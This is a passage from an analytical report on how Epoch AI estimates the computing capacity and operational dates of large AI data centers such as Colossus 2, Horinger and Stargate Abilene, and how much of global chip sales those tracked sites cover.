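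The later stages use the GB300, whose B300 chips have the same dense 8-bit speed as the B200, so capacity grows in proportion to the number of chips. For June, SpaceX gave only minimum figures, which Epoch AI treated as exact, resulting in an estimate of 946 MW. Epoch AI's own analysis of the equipment suggested slightly less, since the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power supply about 900 MW. These differences are small for estimates of this kind.

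The projection for 2027 is less certain. Epoch AI expects the cooling equipment under construction and in the building plans to bring the total to about 1.39 GW. The site would need mobile coolers to reach 1.5 GW.

### The revision of November 2026

On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site in power. By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised the figures to 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW, making Colossus 2 the largest site by both measures.

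Epoch AI gave no reason for the increase of 363,000 H100e and 300 MW when it published the new total. On both measures, the increase is 51% of the 712,000 H100e and 585 MW that Epoch AI had projected a third building would add by February 2027. Most likely, Epoch AI now counts about half of that expansion as operational, roughly three months ahead of the date it had projected for the whole. It may instead have raised its estimate for the first two buildings, since SpaceX had given only minimum figures for the June stage.

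The increase corresponds to about 144,000 chips, far too many to install in three days, so the change must reflect new evidence about earlier work. In the same three days, Meta's Prometheus site entered the top five by power at 676 MW, while the fifth-largest site had previously been listed at 473 MW. Epoch AI may have reviewed several sites at once. The date a published estimate changes can be a poor guide to when the capacity was installed.

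### How much computing a megawatt supports

The amount of H100e per unit of IT power differs between sites, so power alone can be a misleading measure of computing capacity. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, including its entry for Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google TPUv7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,395 |
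| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia, mostly B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports about 1.6 times as much 8-bit computing as one at New Carlisle and 2.6 times as much as one at Horinger. The age of the chips accounts for some of the variation. Colossus 1, which opened in 2024 with H100s, supports about a third less computing per megawatt than Colossus 2, which has the same owner and supplier.

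New Carlisle's average also combines older and newer equipment. Before 19 October 2026, Epoch AI listed the site at 686,000 H100e on 910 MW, or 754 per megawatt. The expansion it recorded that day added 132,000 H100e on 127 MW, or 1,039 per megawatt, so the new halls probably contain a newer generation of Trainium. Amazon rates the Trainium2 at about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.66 H100e. If the first 910 MW held only Trainium2s, the site had just over a million of them. Abilene exceeds New Carlisle's capacity with about 400,000 Nvidia chips.

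For some of these ratios, Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from power. Those ratios follow from its assumptions about the chip's speed, power rating and overheads, so they can't be evidence that the assumptions are right. The ratio for Colossus 2 is stronger evidence because SpaceX disclosed chips and power separately for the data center's first stages.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

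Epoch AI had to estimate both the power and the type of chip at the Horinger site, because there were no official figures for either. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI measured the rooftop fans and estimated a capacity of 286 MW for four densely cooled buildings. It then compared this estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

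Because not all of that capacity is in use, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks occupied in the Horinger area. This reduces 286 MW to 217 MW, close to the 216 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects when the fourth building opens. The three buildings already operating account for 170 MW. The first opened by June 2025, and the others followed in May and August 2026. Satellite images show coloured smears, which appear over spinning fans, and Epoch AI used these as part of its evidence that the buildings were running.

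Epoch AI then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for installation time, to infer that the buildings contain about 104,700 Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100e. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly estimates that China might need 300,000 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s. Those two clusters equal about 228,000 and 253,000 H100e, respectively.

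When Epoch AI published its study on 6 November 2026, Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 had almost 14 times as much capacity because it had 5.6 times as much IT power and about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. The second figure matches a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by Xataka, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. Epoch AI revised its figures for Colossus 2 later that month, which lowered Horinger's share to 5.5%.

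Xataka concludes that China's bottleneck is chips rather than electricity. The comparison between two sites can't establish that by itself, since most of the gap comes from Horinger's smaller power capacity. Huawei's production provides better evidence. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu says the company can't make enough chips to meet demand in China. Epoch AI identifies a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as the main constraint. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, the lower speed of each Huawei chip will be a larger part of the problem.

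Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026. Local officials announced in September that the fourth building had passed a completion filing, and Epoch AI allows three more months to install servers. A fifth AI building, due in early 2028, should raise the total to 141,000 H100e on 351 MW. That building can reportedly hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI applies the same 76% occupancy and assumes the chips will be Huawei's new Ascend 950DT.

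The new building would add only 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or about 270 per megawatt, which is fewer than the existing buildings provide. The 950DT performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, compared with roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the older 910C. But the 950DT can perform 4-bit operations at twice its 8-bit speed, which the H100e count doesn't include.

### Mistakes with speeds and number formats

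Chip makers advertise several speeds for the same chip, depending on the length of the numbers and on whether they assume sparsity. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second. The choice makes a large difference to the apparent size of a cluster. The table shows what happens to 100,000 B300 chips if an analyst divides each advertised speed by the H100's dense 8-bit speed:

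| Speed of the B300 | Total operations per second | Result in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 126,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 253,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 505,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 758,000 |

Only 253,000 is correct, and the four results span a factor of six. Using the 16-bit speed would give the right answer if the analyst also used the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed. That works for chips that double their speed from 16-bit to 8-bit. A chip with no faster 8-bit mode would appear twice as powerful in a 16-bit comparison as in an 8-bit one. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, so it can't be a like-for-like baseline for 4-bit speeds.

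Epoch AI's 8-bit ratings can use either floating-point numbers or integers. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, so its rating relies on integers. Its H100e figure therefore somewhat overstates how well the chip would handle a training run designed for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

Published comparisons can mix dense and sparse speeds. A table in the Tom's Hardware article lists 8-bit speeds of 4 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's H200 and 10 × 10¹⁵ for the B300, both assuming sparsity. It also lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Rubin chip, the R200, but Epoch AI's figures for Cedar Rapids imply that this is the dense speed. The table therefore makes the R200 look 1.75 times as fast as the B300, when the ratio of their dense speeds is 3.5.

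The same mistake affects the article's comparison with China. It lists Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in 2027, at 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and the H200 at 4 × 10¹⁵. If Huawei's figure is dense, as Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, the 960DT would roughly match the H200 instead of running at half its speed.

### What H100e misses about inference

An H100e figure measures only arithmetic, even when it is calculated correctly. To produce an answer, a chip must also repeatedly read the model and the stored conversation from memory, so memory and the links between chips often limit inference more than arithmetic does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same definition of H100e as Epoch AI and cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure of computing capacity.

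Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Li assumes a demanding workload in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. These details come from *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an account of the research on the Russian technology site iXBT.

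In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. This produced the growth rates given earlier. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) and 8-bit computing capacity by a factor of 2.6. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but 50% of the 8-bit capacity. Li's model gives a GB300 chip eight times the inference capacity of an H200, although its dense 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

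The interval understates the uncertainty in the growth rate because it covers only which chips companies bought and how many. When Epoch AI tested the index with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate doesn't change if every chip falls short by the same proportion, but it is lower than 4.6 times if only Blackwell chips such as the GB300 do, because they probably made up a larger share of the total in 2026 than a year earlier.

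Other evidence supports a large advantage for Blackwell. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 NVL72 can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a manufacturer's best case, but it comes from a benchmark designed by an independent firm, Artificial Analysis. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and requires the system to respond within set times. Its requests average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the length Li assumes. Blackwell's advantage depends on the model and the workload, so no single factor can convert H100e into inference capacity.

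H100e understated the improvement in inference when companies moved to Blackwell, but based on Li's model, it would overstate the improvement when they move to Rubin. The model predicts that moving from the GB300 to Rubin will raise inference capacity per chip by about 2.2 times, while dense 8-bit speed rises 3.5 times. H100e is still a reasonable unit for comparing sites with training runs, which depend more heavily on arithmetic, but growth in H100e is a poor guide to growth in the number of users or agents a company can serve.

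Measuring capacity in H100e can distort comparisons with Chinese sites that use Nvidia's H20. Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed far more than its memory, so the chip is much better at inference than its H100e rating implies. When Epoch AI added 83,600 H20s to its estimate for Wuhu, the site's estimated capacity in H100e fell sharply, but its capacity to serve users may have fallen much less.

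## Deciding when capacity is operating: the case of Stargate Abilene

To measure growth, researchers need to know both how much capacity there was and when it started operating. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since 2024. At that pace, dating a site's capacity three months too early has the same effect as overstating its size by a factor of 2^(3/7), or 1.35. That is about as large as the usual margin of error in Epoch AI's power estimates, which is a factor of 1.4. A six-month error is equivalent to a factor of 1.8.

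OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how researchers decide when capacity started operating. Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The companies have said a good deal about its progress, and satellite images cover most stages of construction, but Epoch AI has still had to move several of its dates for the campus by months.

### Which date a company means

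Announced dates are plans and may not be met. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe, the first two buildings at Abilene were planned to be energized in the first half of 2025 and the other six in mid-2026. An energized building has electricity but may contain few or no chips.

"Live" usually means that some of the computers are running, but not necessarily all of them. "Delivered" is more ambiguous. Oracle began delivering server racks to Abilene in June 2025, which means only that equipment was arriving. At another Stargate site in Texas, the developer Vantage uses "delivery" for the day it hands a finished building to its tenant. When Oracle says it has delivered capacity to a customer, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and not the building.

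Epoch AI notes that companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from the day a site first draws power and others from the day a computing cluster comes online. In its timeline for Abilene, Epoch AI adds all of a building's chips on a single day, once it thinks the building is fully operational. The chips actually arrive over several months, so the timeline shows no capacity at Abilene in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI was already running some work there.

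Capacity that has started operating can also go out of service temporarily. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* reports that winter weather in early 2026 affected some of the liquid cooling machinery and took buildings at Abilene offline for days. Epoch AI's timeline doesn't subtract such outages.

### What one building holds

Abilene's eight buildings are nearly identical, so estimating the site's capacity is mostly a matter of counting the buildings in operation. Crusoe disclosed that each would hold about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and have 103 MW of IT power. The entries in Epoch AI's dataset imply 50,400 chips per building, which is exactly 700 racks of 72:

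700 × 72 = 50,400 chips

50,400 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 127,000 H100e

Eight buildings therefore have 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e. Epoch AI's chip formula gives about 105 MW for 50,400 B200 chips, close to Crusoe's figure.

Epoch AI thinks Buildings 3 and 4 contain the newer B300. Their chillers are slightly larger than those of the first two buildings, which suggests the same number of servers with a little more power each. Sales of the B300 were also rising at the time. An error here would not change the site's capacity in H100e, because the two chips have the same dense 8-bit speed.

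Facility power is less certain. Epoch AI has six estimates of it, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models, and they range from 139 to 190 MW per building. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The chip formula gives almost the same result for 50,000 chips at a peak PUE of 1.4:

50,000 × 1,200 W × 2.44 ≈ 146 MW

Epoch AI probably chose 147 MW per building because it prefers estimates based on chip counts to those based on cooling equipment. That value also fits the 1.2 GW that the companies announced for the campus, since eight buildings would need 1.18 GW at 147 MW each, but 1.52 GW at 190 MW each. The dataset now uses 144 MW per building, which is Crusoe's figure of 103 MW multiplied by 1.4.

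The companies' announcements mix IT power and facility power. Husch Blackwell gives "more than 200 megawatts" for the first two buildings, which fits their IT power of 206 MW. The 1.2 GW announced for all eight buildings is 150 MW each, so it must be facility power. Scaling the first figure up to eight buildings would give about 800 MW, a third less than the announced total.

The site gets its electricity from the Texas grid and from on-site gas turbines. The first substation dates from 2022 and had a capacity of 200 MW, and Crusoe later added a 1 GW substation. Epoch AI considers the first substation, which was expanded in 2024, sufficient for two buildings. But it estimates that the two buildings need 288 MW at peak, so the substation is sufficient only if the expansion raised its capacity well above 200 MW or the turbines supply the rest. In a September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle (2025) said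 the gas plant would eventually provide backup power in place of diesel generators. The plant was still supplying part of the site's regular power in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

### The first two buildings

Builders began clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 around 31 May 2024. A satellite image from 28 June 2025 showed Building 1 nearly complete, with its chillers in place. The first server racks arrived that month, but a regulatory filing listed September as the due date for the interior work.

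Evidence from late September 2025 conflicted on whether one or two buildings were running. According to Oracle's fact sheet, dated 23 September, one building was running and the other seven should be complete in mid-2026. An image taken three days later supported this, with cars parked in neat rows beside Building 1 and trucks and construction equipment still surrounding Building 2. On 30 September, however, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase, which consists of both buildings, was "up and running".

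RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* took this to mean that two buildings were live. In November 2025, Epoch AI also said both were probably fully operational in the September image. It now counts only Building 1 as operational from 26 September. Crusoe had said only that both buildings had power and that the campus had begun early training and inference work, which could be true with one building full and the other nearly empty. Epoch AI thinks the three months since the first racks arrived were long enough to install about 50,000 chips.

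Epoch AI treats Building 2 as operating from 24 December 2025, the planned completion date for four data halls and an office in a filing with the Texas licensing department. A planned date alone is weak evidence, but two observations support it. In an image from 15 January 2026, Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1. Oracle had also told investors in December that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200 chips, according to Converge Digest. That is 95% of the 100,800 that two buildings hold.

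### The correction of April 2026

The January image showed that Building 3 had all its power and cooling equipment and Building 4 had about 80% of its chillers. Epoch AI expected Building 3 to start operating within about three months. Oracle said in a post on 9 March that two buildings were operational and the rest were under construction (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026).

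By 24 March, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, and so did the gas plant. The completion date for Building 4 in a regulatory filing had also passed. But fewer cars stood beside these buildings than beside the first two, which suggested that workers were still bringing Buildings 3 and 4 into service. Epoch AI nevertheless estimated that both had started operating on 1 April.

Epoch AI's overview of the Stargate sites, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), gave Abilene 0.6 GW of operational capacity when it was first published on 17 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI took this to mean that only the first two buildings were running, and moved the expected start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. The next day, it reduced the figure in its overview to 0.3 GW, which is therefore the better figure to use. The corrected version still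 describes four of the eight buildings as operating, but its figures of 0.3 GW and 250,000 H100e are for two.

Oracle's 200 MW and Epoch AI's 0.3 GW are consistent because Oracle's figure is IT power and Epoch AI's is facility power. An analyst who mistook the 200 MW for facility power would have concluded that fewer than one and a half buildings were running.

Epoch AI settled on 23 May as the date Buildings 3 and 4 began operating, about a month after Oracle's post. By that date, they had taken roughly 16 months to go from land clearing to operation, like Building 1. The later date alone greatly lowered the site's growth rate. If four buildings were operating on 1 April, capacity had doubled in the 98 days since 24 December, equivalent to 13-fold growth in a year. With the later date, it doubled in 150 days, equivalent to 5.4-fold growth in a year. To lower the growth rate as much without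 changing the date, Epoch AI would have had to cut its estimate of the four buildings' capacity by about a fifth, from 509,000 to 400,000 H100e.

Later statements suggest that even 23 May was slightly early. In June 2026, Oracle reported that it had delivered 42% of Abilene's total capacity, less than the 50% that four buildings would provide. Oracle's chip deliveries support the lower figure. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle co-CEO Clay Magouyrk as saying that the company delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 in that quarter. Adding the 96,000 from December gives 165,000 chips by the end of May, or 41% of the full campus's 403,200.

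At 42%, Buildings 3 and 4 were about two thirds full, and the site had about 428,000 H100e instead of the 509,000 in Epoch AI's timeline. If Oracle filled the rest of those buildings first, at its average pace for the summer, it would have finished around the end of June. Epoch AI's date would then be about five weeks early.

### The last four buildings

In June, Oracle also said it expected to deliver another 35% of the capacity over the next three months, according to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*, and the remainder in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest. An image from late July showed that Buildings 5 to 8 were structurally complete and had roofs, but work inside them was continuing.

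On 10 September, Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75% of total capacity. This was close to the 77% implied by Oracle's June schedule. The chip deliveries are again consistent with the building count. The 96,000 chips from December, 69,000 from the spring and 131,000 from the summer add up to 296,000, and six buildings hold 302,400. The sum is slightly low partly because it omits any chips that arrived between the December statement and the end of February.

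Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building, even though Buildings 3 and 4 seem to need slightly more power than the first two. Oracle probably multiplied the design capacity by the number of buildings instead of measuring what the equipment could draw. Its statement is therefore good evidence that six buildings were ready, but not a second estimate of how much power each one has.

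Epoch AI counts Buildings 5 and 6 as operating from the day of Magouyrk's statement. They must have been ready by then, but could have been ready weeks earlier.

Buildings 7 and 8 have no such confirmation. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. It assumed that Building 3 had started operating in April, seven months after the September image, and estimated that Building 8 would be ready by early November. Epoch AI's timeline now has Building 3 starting on 23 May, eight months after the image, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to 18 November. Both dates fit Oracle's June schedule, which implied that the last buildings would be ready by the end of November.

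| Buildings | Operational from | Main evidence for the date | Total IT power | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | Company statements and a satellite image | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | State filing, supported by chip deliveries | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | Extrapolation from Oracle's April post and Building 1's schedule | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e |
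| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement that it had delivered them | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | Extrapolation from Building 3's progress | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

A quarter of Abilene's listed capacity (206 MW and 255,000 H100e) therefore depends on an extrapolation. If Buildings 7 and 8 weren't yet running in early December, the site would have had less computing capacity than Amazon's New Carlisle site, instead of about 25% more.

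### How large the date errors are

Operational dates are usually off by about three months for the largest sites and six months for others. Epoch AI's revisions at Abilene fit the three-month figure. It pushed back its dates for Building 2 by 89 days, Buildings 3 and 4 by 52 days, and Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. In June 2026, it expected the last four buildings to start operating on 1 November, but it moved two of them 52 days earlier after Oracle's September statement.

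Less evidence is available for most sites than for Abilene. Free satellite images are available every few days in clear weather, but images sharp enough to show cars or chillers come only sporadically, so months can pass between useful views of a building. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell whether equipment is running, and it lists drone images among its evidence for Abilene.

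When there is no direct sign of operation, Epoch AI must assume how long the remaining work will take. Its study of construction times allows 150 days from a finished roof to the start of operation, or longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. For future buildings at the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI adds six months to the completion date in the state filing. It added nothing to the filing date for Abilene's Building 2, and the chip deliveries suggest this was right. Adding six months would have put that building's start in late June 2026, two months after Oracle said 200 MW was operational.

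A date error matters less when researchers measure growth over a longer period. If capacity grows tenfold in 24 months, it grows by a factor of 3.2 a year. If that growth actually took 27 months, the yearly factor is 2.8, about 12% lower. By contrast, the seven-week correction at Abilene cut a growth rate measured over a few months by more than half.

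## Adding up the sites and estimating what is missing

Once every site has a capacity for each date, adding the sites up is easy. The harder part is working out how much of the world's AI computing capacity the list leaves out. Epoch AI does this by comparing the sum with the number of AI chips that companies have sold:

coverage = H100e operating at tracked sites / H100e sold up to three months earlier

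On 31 March 2026, the sites that Epoch AI tracked had 5.2 million H100e in operation. Chip designers had sold 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the tracked sites covered 26% of sales. The comparison uses sales from three months earlier to allow for delivery and installation.

### Estimating the world total from chip sales

For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue by price, so an error in the price causes an error in the chip count. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to the Hopper generation, excluding chips made for China. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 4 million chips. Jensen Huang's figure of 4 million chips was for $100 billion of revenue, or $25,000 per chip. At that price, $126 billion would have bought about 5 million. Part of the revenue may have come from complete servers or from the L40, a cheaper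 chip that Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of it. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% margin Google would pay:

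$5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500

Epoch AI's central estimate is $12,000 per chip for the more expensive chip and $4,100 for the TPUv6e. Google's $12 billion would therefore buy 1 million of the more expensive chips or 2.9 million TPUv6es, and Epoch AI has to judge the mix from product launches and conversations with experts. Because the more expensive chip is also much faster, misjudging the mix causes a smaller error in H100e than in the number of chips.

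The largest known error was in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. Epoch AI had based its estimate partly on two sites that Anthropic uses, New Carlisle and one in Madison County, Mississippi, which together had about a million of the chips. Amazon's figure implies that these sites held 74% of all Trainium2s, rather than the roughly 40% implied by Epoch AI's estimate.

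For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, possibly counting only those made entirely in China, while SemiAnalysis projected 805,000. Epoch AI uses about 800,000, equal to 530,000 H100e. AMD said its AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but it doesn't regularly separate that revenue from sales of ordinary processors.

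Errors in the estimates for smaller chip designers have little effect on the world total. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 65% of the total for the companies included. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. A 10% error in Nvidia's figure would be larger than Amazon's whole contribution.

Epoch AI leaves out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, Intel's Gaudi and chips from startups such as Cerebras. It thinks they make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. If they made up the full 10%, a coverage of 46% would fall to about 41%.

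### Coverage since November 2025

Epoch AI has published four estimates of coverage:

| Date | Sites | Tracked capacity | World total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million H100e | 15 million H100e | 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | – | 5.2 million H100e | 20.2 million H100e | 26% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | – | – | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 | about 16 million H100e (inferred) | about 35 million H100e (inferred) | 46% |

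Dividing 2.5 million by 15 million gives 17%, which Epoch AI rounded to about 15%.

The December totals in the table come from a rough calculation. The five largest sites have 4.85 million H100e on 4.42 GW of IT power, or about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. The other 94 sites have 11.3 GW. If they average between 800 and 1,100 H100e per megawatt, all 99 sites have 14 to 17 million H100e. At 46% coverage, the world total would be 30 to 38 million.

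An estimate from sales gives a similar figure. The five designers in Voronoi's ranking sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have since grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the cumulative total reached about 33 million at the end of June 2026 and 39 million in early September, three months before the latest coverage estimate.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 30% to 79% for the December figure. With 16 million H100e at the tracked sites, 30% coverage would mean a world total of 53 million, and 79% would mean 20 million. Chip designers had already sold 20 million by the end of 2025, so coverage that high is plausible only if the tracked sites have much more capacity than Epoch AI thinks.

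Coverage also depends on the assumed installation time. Assuming no installation time would give a world total of about 26 million H100e for March 2026 and coverage of 20%, while assuming six months would give 15.7 million and 33%.

### Why the tracked total grows too fast

Much of the apparent growth in capacity at tracked sites between November 2025 and March 2026 came from Epoch AI finding sites that were already running. Tracked capacity rose by a factor of 2.1, from 2.5 to 5.2 million H100e, a pace that would multiply it more than sixfold in a year. Over the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of the world total rose by a factor of only 1.35, from 15 to 20.2 million H100e.

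The difference between 2.1 and 1.35 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the two world totals are less than five months apart. The November total did not allow for installation time and probably covered sales to about the end of September. Subtracting the fourth quarter's 4.5 million from 20.2 million gives 15.7 million, close to the November figure, so the increase from 15 to 20.2 million was roughly one quarter's sales. With a three-month installation lag at both dates, the world total would have risen from about 13.4 to 20.2 million, a factor of 1.5.

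A better way to measure growth is to include a data center discovered in 2026 in the 2025 total if it was already running then. Epoch AI's June 2026 dataset makes this possible because it lists each site's capacity on a series of dates. Adding up each site's latest entry as of each date gives about 3.1 million H100e on 4 November 2025 and 4.9 million on 31 March 2026. The total grew by a factor of 1.6, which is much closer to the world estimate.

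Estimating the total for a past date requires a rule for the days between observations. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, draws straight lines between observations, but capacity usually arrives one building at a time. Epoch AI dates large additions at Colossus 2 and Fairwater Wisconsin to April 2026. Straight lines would count about 600,000 H100e of that capacity in the total for 31 March, before it was running. How these gaps are filled may explain why the dated entries add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's published total of 5.2 million.

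Over longer periods, back-dating has a bias of its own. Epoch AI looks for sites that are large now or soon will be, and it mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Such a group starts from a very low base. Choosing a fixed set of sites that were running at the start has the opposite bias, because it misses every site that opens later. The June dataset shows how far apart the results can be:

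| What is measured | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites already running in March 2025 | 0.9 million H100e | 1.7 million H100e | 1.9× |
| All sites in the dataset, back-dated | 0.9 million H100e | 4.9 million H100e | 5.5× |
| Chips sold worldwide, with a three-month lag | 7–10 million H100e | 20.2 million H100e | 2.0–2.9× |

The world total for March 2025 is a range because sales during 2025 are uncertain. Epoch AI puts those sales at over 10 million H100e, and they would have been about 13 million if quarterly sales had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year.

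Analysts can also correct for missing sites by dividing the tracked total by coverage. This is circular for computing capacity, because Epoch AI calculates coverage from chip sales and the division returns the sales estimate. The method is more useful for quantities that sales data don't include, such as the power of whole facilities. The 99 sites have 20.4 GW of facility power, so the world's AI data centers would have about 44 GW if the missing ones use power equally efficiently. The total could be higher if the missing sites have older chips, which do less computing per watt.

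Even over a few days, the total can rise mainly because estimates for existing sites were revised. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Data centers* page listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and the version with 99 sites lists 15.7 GW. The revisions to Colossus 2 and Prometheus account for at least 500 MW of that 600 MW increase, so the three new sites account for no more than about 100 MW unless other estimates fell.

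Epoch AI sorts changes to its data into newly added sites, revisions and construction progress, which helps to separate real growth from better information, but not completely. On 28 October 2026, it recorded 255,000 additional H100e at Abilene as a revision, although the increase reflected two buildings that had started operating by September. Counting only the entries labelled as construction progress would have missed this increase.

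### Growth in the world total and in new sales

The total number of chips in the world is a stock, and the number sold each quarter is a flow that adds to it. The two can grow at different rates, and people often confuse them in reports.

In January 2026, Emberson fitted a trend to the amount of AI computing capacity sold each quarter and found that it had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1 times (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). This is the growth rate of quarterly sales, although it is often quoted as growth in the world's total capacity.

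The lower rate of 2.5 times a year since 2024 comes from an October 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The analysis also measures the flow, but leaves out the surge of 2023. Growth shows signs of having slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

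A single designer's quarterly sales can be much more uneven. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Voronoi's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was almost 1 million, so sales barely changed over the next two quarters and then doubled in the third. Over all three quarters, sales grew at a rate of 2.6 times a year, close to the rate for the industry.

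The growth of the stock depends on how large new sales are compared with everything sold before. At the end of 2025 the stock was 20.2 million H100e, and designers were selling 4.5 million a quarter. If quarterly sales grow 2.5 times a year, they add about 33 million H100e in 2026:

(20.2 + 33) / 20.2 = 2.6

If quarterly sales don't grow at all, they add 18 million:

(20.2 + 18) / 20.2 = 1.9

So the world total would nearly double in a year even if chip production stopped growing. A slowdown would appear much earlier in quarterly sales than in the total. The first result also matches Li's estimate that the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

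### The International Energy Agency's count

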